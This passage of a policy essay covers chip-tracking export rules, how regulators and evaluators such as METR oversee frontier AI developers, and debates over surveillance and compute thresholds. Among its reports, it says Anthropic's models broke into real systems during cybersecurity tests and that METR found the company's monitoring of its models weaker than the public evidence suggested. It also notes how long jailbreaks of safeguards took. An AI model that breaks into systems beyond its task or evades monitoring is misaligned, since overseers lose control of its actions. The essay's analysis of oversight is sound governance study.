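A location check is technically different from a back door, because a chip can reveal roughly where it is by signing a message without accepting commands from the sender. The June amendment does not direct Commerce to require a "kill switch" or a feature that stops a chip from working outside an approved area, but it does not forbid either one. Foster plans a stricter bill under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and could not connect until the licence had been verified. The US government could then disable a foreign data centre by refusing to renew its licences.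 China's concern is therefore easier to defend as a prediction about American policy than as a claim about the H20.

Parameter, an investment website, reports that Chinese officials warned Nvidia against adding vulnerabilities to its products and, after security reviews, blocked domestic technology companies from buying its hardware. When the United States approved sales of the more powerful H200 in December 2025, in return for 25% of the proceeds, Beijing did not immediately agree to allow the imports. China also wants its own chip industry to grow, and a security warning about an American competitor helps with that, so the refusals do not show how seriously officials take the threat.

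By July 2026 China was objecting to the wider legislation. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes its response to three export measures added to the defence bill. According to McGuire, the final text would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Because the tracking rules are in the same bill as this ban, a Chinese official would have little reason to see the tracking as neutral.

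### What falls on the host states

Under the rules, companies in Malaysia and Singapore, unlike those in China, can still buy advanced American chips, but the licences take time and the checks continue after delivery. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. He worried about "vilifying an entire region", but said his company would readily use Fleet Intelligence if that helped it to get approval. Sellers benefit from fewer delays, but his answer also shows that buyers have little choice about being tracked.

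Two companies in the same Malaysian industrial park could face different rules. An American cloud company might qualify for the exception to the export rule and, under the Chip Security Act, vouch for its own chips. A Malaysian competitor would need a licence, and could vouch for its chips only if Commerce decided it was reliable. The difference has some logic, since American courts can punish an American company more easily, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over their local competitors.

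Both host governments had already acted against smuggling. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips, and that July Malaysia began requiring permits to export or trans-ship advanced American AI chips. Each had its own reasons to act, including its reputation as a place to trade, but these measures did not keep either country off the list in November 2026. A government that sees no benefit from helping with enforcement may be less willing to help again.

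Host governments have some influence over how tracking works. The June amendment would require Commerce to explain how the rules would apply in countries with privacy laws or laws that keep data at home, and to be flexible where necessary. A country could also forbid the tracking software, at the risk of losing its supply of chips. But it has no formal way to dispute an American finding about a data centre on its soil. Companies have little more recourse, because the amendment would apply the procedures of existing export law, which largely exempts Commerce's decisions from ordinary court review.

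This would matter most when a check goes wrong. Suppose a Malaysian provider has 10,000 chips and 1% are in storage or under repair on a given day. Those 100 chips would fail to reply, just as smuggled chips would. The June amendment gives companies reasonable time for repairs before they would have to report the failure, but Commerce would decide what is reasonable. The host government might learn of the problem only when the next shipment failed to arrive.

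### Practice for a treaty, or a reason to refuse one

Avellar and Grunewald suggest testing treaty methods in export enforcement, and the technical case for this is strong. Treaty designers would need to know how often honest chips fail to answer, how long signing takes on real hardware and which tricks smugglers try. Fleet Intelligence could provide this experience on a scale that no laboratory can match. Rehman adds that Commerce's records of where each exported chip is and who uses it could help verify a treaty. Inspectors could check their chip counts against these records.

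But a treaty would cover more than exported chips. The June amendment does not direct Commerce to apply the rules inside the United States, where a Chinese verifier would most want to look. The records would help Americans trace chips in Johor, but China could not use them to check on chips in Texas. The records would also omit chips that China makes for itself. If tracking leads more foreign buyers to choose Chinese chips, they will cover a shrinking share of the world's computing power.

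The U.S. House of Representatives' original *Chip Security Act* (2025) presented tracking as part of an exchange. Better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible export controls, and "more international partners" could receive larger shipments. The monitoring would still be one-sided, but the monitored party would get something in return, as Iran did under the 2015 nuclear deal. The June amendment only asks Commerce to recommend more flexibility where it sees fit. Malaysia and Singapore have so far faced both the checks and the licence requirement.

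Trust may be harder to transfer to a treaty than technology is. Iraq's experience with UNSCOM suggests that governments remember when someone uses monitoring equipment for another purpose. If Fleet Intelligence turned out to be supplying American intelligence agencies with details of foreign customers' work, governments would also distrust a treaty that used similar software, even if different people ran it. The same could happen if the US government used the tool to pressure a country in an unrelated trade dispute.

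The United States could reduce this risk without waiting for its talks with China to produce an agreement. It could run the same location checks on a sample of chips in American data centres, let an organisation in a third country operate some of the servers, and publish how often the system reports the wrong location for a chip that is where its owner says it is. None of this would reveal what the chips were computing. It would inconvenience American companies somewhat, and they would probably object, as Rudometkin did, that they had already passed the necessary checks.

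## How governments and outside evaluators watch developers

No federal law gives the US government a general right to examine the models that developers train in the United States, although Congress may soon make American companies track the chips they sell abroad. The European Union does have a right to examine models sold in Europe, including American ones. Elsewhere, outsiders learn about a frontier model mostly from its developer or from evaluators the developer has invited.

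### Who can demand what

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, its powers over general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Office can demand documents. If these aren't enough to determine whether the developer is complying, or if the Office suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and can ask for access to the source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

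These enforcement powers took effect only on 2 August 2026. They don't cover military models and may not cover models that a developer uses only internally.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on publication. Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that describes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. California cannot demand to test a model. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

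New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has technical staff but no power to compel anyone. It tests models under voluntary agreements. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly.

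The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel documents and testimony, but its job is to police unfair and deceptive business practices, and it has little experience testing AI models. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), it wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. These powers fit quite well with California's law, because the FTC can compare the promises in a company's published safety framework with its conduct.

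Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on developers' consent, and its testing has found that models' safeguards have become harder to get around. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, said on a panel recorded in dig.watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026) that at the beginning of 2025 the institute could find a method that worked on a wide range of harmful questions within minutes. By February 2026, he said, this took seven to ten hours with the latest models.

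China requires the most paperwork before launch. Since March 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China has required major platforms to file details of any recommendation algorithm that could affect public opinion, along with a self-assessment. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) explains that companies must update these filings and that major changes can trigger a security review. Rules from 2023 extend the filings to generative AI and require providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors. But much of the review concerns political content, and the rules don't cover models that a company doesn't offer to the public.

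| Watcher | Can it compel access? | What the public sees | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, including to the model | Summaries of training data and a list of systemic-risk models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California | Reports only | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Reports only | Much the same | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
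| CAISI | No | Selected results | None |
| FTC | Documents and testimony | Complaints and settlements | Orders, with fines for breaking them |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Selected results | None |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, for public services | Lists of registered services | Fines and suspension of the service |

The EU's maximum fine is much larger than California's. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could gain $50 million by skipping a required safety test and launching early. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so if that were the only cost, the developer would be $49 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion, so a 4% chance of having to pay it would be enough to deter the developer. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, though, and a scandal could cost the developer much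 more than California's fine.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend, which could be disastrous if it has access to important systems. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this part of the report.

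For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic granted the access and kept the right to redact or veto the review, but did neither. METR made some small changes after reading Anthropic's comments but did not alter its conclusions.

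METR agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's main reason for thinking the risk was low may therefore not apply to the next model, which could be capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

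The public version of Anthropic's report left out examples that METR had read, and which led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report alone would probably have trusted the monitoring too much, and even those who also read METR's review could not check how METR had interpreted the examples.

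METR also could not see what Anthropic had left out of the internal report. Such omissions can be accidental. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, staff who were assembling transcripts for METR, which had not yet analysed any, discovered a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth case.

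Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and the company's own model, Claude, reviewed those. One person reading one a minute would have needed about 77 working years. An outside evaluator with the same evidence might have to use an AI model to read it, possibly one from the company under review.

### More access, more redactions

Five days before METR published its review, Anthropic announced better terms for later reviews. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team gets roughly the same access as an employee. The company gave up its veto over what the team publishes but can still require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

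METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

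METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study, a broader right than the one in its announcement. The company said the redactions were meant to protect information that could accelerate its competitors. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. But it says much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and this is where a second opinion would have been most useful.

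The short October review had no redactions, while the much deeper November study had many. Evaluators who see more confidential information have more to leave out, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic had become more secretive. For the same reason, the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a company is.

The November study also showed that a public summary can be accurate but unhelpful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more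 informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What an auditor needs from the company

An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explains that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. An evaluator in its position needs the developer's permission to enter, to see internal data and often to publish. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment, which METR published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Getting four leading companies to join a voluntary exercise is impressive, but any developer that expected a bad result could have stayed out.

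METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study but accepted free use of the company's models. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve, since a team that works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's data depends on the company to do its work.

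Control over the text of an evaluation also varies. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and ten business days of access to the model. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version (METR, 2026).

Even so, METR criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report, finding that the evidence it gave did not support the company's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it.

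A developer's veto over publication can mislead the public even when the reviewers are honest. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, three of which find serious problems, and developers block two of those three. The public would see eight reviews, one of them critical, and would put the rate of serious problems at 12.5% instead of 30%. If evaluators announced each review when it began, as medical researchers register clinical trials, outsiders could at least count the unpublished ones.

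Anthropic compares its new arrangement to banking supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But the law gives bank examiners their access, and a bank cannot remove them because it dislikes their findings. A legal right of access would put AI evaluators in a similar position. The EU comes closest, because the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model even if the developer dislikes them. A public body could also collect a levy from all large developers and choose the evaluators itself, so that no evaluator's income depended on pleasing a client.

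The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on audit standards, wants to make clear how deep an audit went. Its January 2026 paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposes four assurance levels. The lowest is a short audit with limited access to private information. The next requires more internal evidence and is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, auditing would be continuous and strong enough to resist deliberate deception, as a treaty would require. METR's October review, which used a single document written by the company, would rank near the bottom of such a scale. A grade would describe only the depth of the audit, not the quality of its tests.

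Shana Mansbach of the think tank Fathom proposed a more market-based system at the panel dig.watch recorded. Governments would license independent verification organisations to check whether AI systems achieve outcomes such as protecting children or staying under human control. A developer that passed would have a better defence in court, might find it easier to get insurance and could advertise the result. Another panellist, the Japanese legal scholar Hiroki Hibuka, doubted that executives would seek verification without economic benefits like these. Developers could, however, shop around for the most lenient verifier. To prevent this, the government would need enough expertise of its own to identify lenient verifiers and be willing to withdraw their licences.

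### Why developers want limits

Developers have a reasonable security argument for restricting evaluators' access. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run up charges on METR's account for public AI models. In May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considers both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

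Each additional evaluator gives attackers another target. If five evaluators each had an independent 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be almost 10%. Requiring evaluators to work on the developer's laptops reduces this risk because the data never leaves the company. But the company could then watch what the evaluators read, and might work out what they were going to ask next.

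The trade secrets argument is harder to judge. A responsible company might well hide a method that makes AI research much faster, because publishing it could speed up the race that worries safety researchers. A company that cared only about profit would hide it too, so outsiders cannot learn much about a developer's motives from a redaction. Developers could disclose the method confidentially to a regulator without giving it to competitors, and the EU's AI Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets. California lets developers redact their published documents, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

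Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Two and a half evaluators working for eleven weeks cost very little compared with a frontier model, even including the time of the staff they interviewed. The same evaluation could seriously burden a small developer, which is one reason for California's revenue threshold. IFP adds that new rules should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. Voluntary evaluation can do that, since a company that lets METR in may get critical headlines that a competitor avoids by refusing.

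### Regulators that depend on the companies they watch

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control, can happen without bribery. A regulator that learns about new models mainly from their developers may gradually adopt the developers' view of which risks matter and which tests are practical. Its staff may also hope to work for those developers later, as treaty inspectors might. A regulator without the expertise to examine models can end up checking whether a company has followed its own procedures, the habit Power found among auditors.

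Companies can also influence the law. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judged it stronger than a similar proposal, the Frontier Act, in some ways and weaker in others. The bill would have replaced so much state law that he was not sure it was better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected that the bill seemed to make it extremely difficult for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

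Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had played a key role in passing SB 53 when AI regulation was politically unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better. Both accounts can be true, since a company may sincerely want regulation and still prefer one federal rule that it helped write over several state rules that it didn't. Anyone can judge such a draft without deciding whether the company is sincere, by comparing its legal duties before and after the draft.

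Keeping companies at a distance also has drawbacks, because a regulator that never talks to developers will write rules that don't fit the technology. The government may also misuse its position. IFP warns against creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Anastasopoulos and Lian give an example from outside AI regulation. During a 2022 banking crisis in the Chinese province of Henan, local officials reportedly turned depositors' COVID health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. A government could use a licensing system for AI models in a similar way, to punish a company for criticizing it.

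### What a foreign government could learn

Chinese officials can learn a good deal about American AI from public sources, without any treaty. Californian law requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, and METR has published an estimate of how fast one leading company is improving its models. This information might persuade Beijing that American developers take some risks seriously, but it might equally persuade Beijing to speed up its own programme. American officials learn less from China's public register, which lists registered services but omits their security assessments.

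The EU can compel evidence from foreign developers that sell in Europe, so its findings could be valuable to countries such as Brazil or Indonesia, which have no comparable power over American or Chinese companies. But the EU's AI Office has to keep most of what it learns confidential, so these countries would usually have to trust its conclusions.

Governments have reasons to doubt a rival's domestic checks. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls on chips for China. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that found the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones. The finding may well have been correct, but a Chinese official would be unlikely to see CAISI as neutral. American officials have similar reasons to doubt filings with China's Cyberspace Administration, which answers to the same leadership that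 directs the country's AI strategy. Local officials in China also have incentives to manipulate the figures they report, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian.

Even an honest domestic check could miss the projects that a rival fears most. European law exempts military AI, and China's rules exempt models that are not for the public. METR sees only what Anthropic shows it, so a foreign government cannot use its findings to learn about a classified project elsewhere.

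Findings are more believable when they embarrass the publisher's own side. Beijing would probably give more weight to METR's statement that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked than to METR's agreement that the risk was low, because neither METR nor Anthropic had an obvious reason to invent the weakness. A government that fined one of its own leading developers would send a similar signal.

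Evaluators could also prepare now for a time when outsiders are allowed to see more. METR could publish a hash of each unredacted report on the day it released the public version. If the United States and China later agreed to share some of the evidence, Chinese experts could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the report since then. They would still have to decide whether to believe the report. Inviting evaluators from a third country to join the original assessment would help, although Anthropic would then have to trust them with its secrets as well.

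## How far monitoring should reach into ordinary computing

METR and the EU's AI Office can concentrate on a few companies because hardly anyone else can afford to train the most capable models. As training gets cheaper, a government that wants to control a dangerous capability may have to watch universities, then small firms, and eventually people at home. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known case for watching everyone, although he stops short of recommending it.

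### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and inventions can't be undone. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than care. Atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, no government could have kept the method secret for long or confiscated all the glass.

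Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law or reliably solve global problems together, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or something equally bad. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

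| Kind of vulnerability | Bostrom's example | Would watching individuals help? |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1: individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Yes, and other defences may fail |
| Type 2a: powerful actors gain by causing it | Nuclear weapons that reward whoever strikes first | Probably little, and it could make things worse |
| Type 2b: many people gain from small harms that add up | A much worse form of global warming | Sometimes, though later penalties may be enough |
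| Type 0: a technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Hardly, because nobody expects the harm |

Bostrom's AI example is a race to superintelligence, in which a leading developer must choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to someone less careful. That is a Type 2a problem, which involves a few powerful actors and calls for agreements between them. His argument for watching everyone would apply to AI only if individuals could get hold of a dangerous system, which would make AI a Type 1 problem.

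For Type 1, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to the cloud. AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If it finds something suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station reviews the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that if the system cost $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. The $140 is an assumption about future prices.

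Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name deliberately, and he does not judge in the paper whether its benefits outweigh its dangers. But he argues that waiting for a clear threat could leave too little time, because such a system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might spread within days. One option is to build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a later government could switch on.

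### Abuse, permanence and error

The most serious objection is that the people running the system might abuse it and then be impossible to remove. Opponents could not organise, and if a world government fell into the wrong hands, there would be no rival country to show that life could be better. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a tentative online essay, rejects worldwide real-time surveillance for now partly because of this risk. Bostrom's own categories support the worry. His possible Type 2a vulnerabilities include rulers being able to use an AI police force to kill much of their own population without fearing a revolt. Surveillance could therefore help to cause this kind of disaster even while preventing others.

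Monitoring might also create more of the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* argues that totalitarianism radicalises people, and names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence, and the effect might have to be large to matter. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would reduce Type 1 risk by only 5–10%, because the number of such people needed for a disaster is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. By the same reasoning, doubling their number would increase the risk by only a similar amount.

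False alarms would be a problem even under honest rulers. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, is planning mass destruction, and the system wrongly reports one innocent person in 1,000 each year. It would report about 8 million innocent people a year, or 1,000 for every plotter. One option Bostrom suggests is to have 100 random citizens watch each suspicious clip, with identities hidden, and pass it to the authorities if at least ten are worried. If each viewer had a 5% chance of misjudging an innocent clip, about 3% of innocent clips would go to the authorities, but if the chance were 10%, about 55% would. A system this sensitive to small changes in public mood could do a lot of harm after a terrorist attack.

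Bostrom's main answer to abuse is "structured transparency". The system would run only if several independent parties gave permission, and each official would see only the information needed for a decision. This could make secret abuse harder, but the parties would have to stay independent for decades, and a government that gained control of all of them could activate the whole system.

In *The Transparent Society*, the writer David Brin proposes that ordinary people watch the authorities who watch them. He calls this reciprocal transparency, and argues that surveillance is most dangerous when too few people can use it. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Snooping vs. privacy*, he adds that the public should let its watchdogs see but strictly limit what they may do. For AI monitoring, this might mean a public log of every search that officials make in a chip register, with a right for each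 owner to know who looked and why. Such a log would expose officials who snoop on a competitor or a critic. The two sides would still be unequal, because officials can shut down a laboratory and its owner has no comparable power over them. Brin's limits on what officials may do with information therefore matter at least as much as the public's ability to watch them.

### Why thresholds fall

Suppose a government wants to guard against one capability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and the compute needed to train a model with that capability halves every year. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to 5 × 10²³ after one year and to about 3 × 10²² after five, one thirty-second of the original. If the government left the limit alone, it would still catch the largest training runs but miss smaller ones that could produce the capability.

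The real rate is probably faster than halving, but estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. Researchers often don't know how much compute a model used, and developers can tune models to do well on the tests used for comparison. Epoch AI's *Capabilities index* puts the fall at about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a fall of 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025, and forecasts about twentyfold for the following year.

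The table applies these rates to a limit of 10²⁴ operations. Today, 16 H100 chips would need two years for a run of that size. The last column shows how long the same chips would take to train an equally capable model after two years of progress.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Share of the original limit after five years | Time needed by 16 H100s after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (the low end of Epoch AI's range) | 1/32 | 6 months |
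| 3 times (the older estimate that Scher and Thiergart use) | 1/243 | 81 days |
| 6 times (Epoch AI's index) | 1/7,776 | 20 days |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1/100,000 | 7 days |
| 20 times (MIRI's expectation) | 1/3,200,000 | 2 days |

These rates may exaggerate how much small users gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured progress may come from a few innovations that help large training runs more than small ones. Epoch AI describes one of the paper's comparisons, in which replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 6 in a tiny run and 26 in a run thirty times larger. A home user would therefore gain less from such an innovation than a company would. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so applying the result to frontier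 models means extrapolating very far.

Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, helps small users more. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the computation. Because the larger model has to be trained first, a ban on new frontier models would slow the development of efficient small models through distillation. It would not stop it, because existing models could still be distilled.

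Chips are getting cheaper too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. If that continued while the compute needed for a given job halved each year, a job that required $500,000 worth of chips would require about $2,100 worth after five years. If the compute needed fell to a third each year instead, the job would require about $280 worth. A rule written for well-funded laboratories would then apply to anyone with a gaming computer.

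### The sixteen-chip limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a useful test case because it gives exact limits. MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals owned that many. Running efficiently, they would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so MIRI thinks the agreement could safely leave them unmonitored.

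The limit would affect universities and small firms first. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed it. A department that owned them might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. For any run above 10²² operations, it would have to hand over its code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. It would then need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only training methods on an approved list. A doctoral student with a new method could test it on a small model but not on a medium-sized one. The draft allows exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology, but a small firm would still have to apply for one.

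The definition could also cover people unconnected to AI research. It includes graphics chips that someone could repurpose for AI, and its memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes. Fifty-four gaming computers with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory each would exceed that, so a large gaming café might technically count as a monitored facility. MIRI says the definition of an AI chip needs more work. Negotiators could easily exempt cafés, but any exemption for ordinary equipment would also give people a place to hide chips.

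MIRI expects the chip limit to be hard to enforce, because groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. The limit might need to fall to eight chips. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, keeping the two-year safety margin would require a limit of about five chips after one year and less than one after three years.

The draft agreement has a more immediate gap. It bans using more than 10²³ operations to further train an existing model, a stricter limit than it sets for new models. At the speed MIRI assumes, 16 unmonitored H100s would reach that limit in about 73 days. A small firm could therefore make a prohibited change to a downloaded model in less than three months without owning enough chips to be monitored.

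### Watching researchers instead

MIRI does not want to monitor home computers. It doubts that this would work and calls it "certainly not morally desirable". To avoid the need for it, the draft agreement would restrict research that makes training cheaper. The ban would cover better methods for training general-purpose models, training spread across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Governments could not fund or publish prohibited research, or allow anyone to teach it. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

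If the ban worked, the 16-chip limit could stay unchanged for longer, and millions of computer owners would keep their privacy. The United States and China would instead monitor a much smaller group, interviewing people who had worked on restricted subjects, tracking their employment and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. A researcher in Toronto might have to answer questions from Chinese officials, possibly with a Canadian official in the room.

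MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred may be critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. Monitoring 5,000 people is feasible, and many of them already work under strict confidentiality rules. But the draft concedes that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop an entirely different kind of AI. As that becomes more plausible, governments would want to watch a larger group.

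Researchers would probably also avoid legal work close to the boundary, since a mistake could end a career and officials could reclassify a subject after someone had started working on it. A ban might even draw attention to what it is meant to hide. In Bostrom's story of the easy atomic bomb, after the government closes their field, physics students try to guess why, and some of them work it out.

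American law has some precedent for such secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the courts never settled whether the rule violates freedom of speech. A ban on teaching some kinds of machine learning would almost certainly raise the question again. Nuclear secrecy also had a narrower subject, since far fewer people design bombs than try to make software more efficient.

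MIRI answers the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power, which would threaten freedom more than chip inspections would. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close and the agreement would prevent it. If superintelligence is decades away, the restrictions could do harm for years before they prevented anything. MIRI suggests narrow legal powers, multilateral control and openness as safeguards, but these would need to be in the agreement from the start, because officials rarely give up powers voluntarily.

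### Cloud customers and open models

People who do not own chips can rent them. At $3 an hour for each H100, a run of 10²² operations would cost about $8,400. Customer-identity rules would require cloud providers to find out who was paying. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Bostrom favours similar checks by biotechnology suppliers. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies make DNA for customers, so that people would not need their own machines. Cloud computing already works much like this, so it is a convenient place for checks.

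An identity check intrudes less than an inspection of the computation, because the provider learns the customer's name and payment method but doesn't need to read any code. It therefore also reveals little about what the customer is doing. A customer could also train a model for a month with one provider, save it and continue with another, so that neither provider saw a large run. To catch this, providers would have to pool their records. The pooled records would show who rents computing power and how much, which would interest any government looking for dissidents and any company spying on competitors.

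Falling costs would extend these checks to more people. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, the $8,400 job would cost about $930 after two years, even if rental prices stayed the same. A rule tied to the capability would then cover students and hobbyists, and the provider would find it harder to pick out a dangerous customer among so many small ones.

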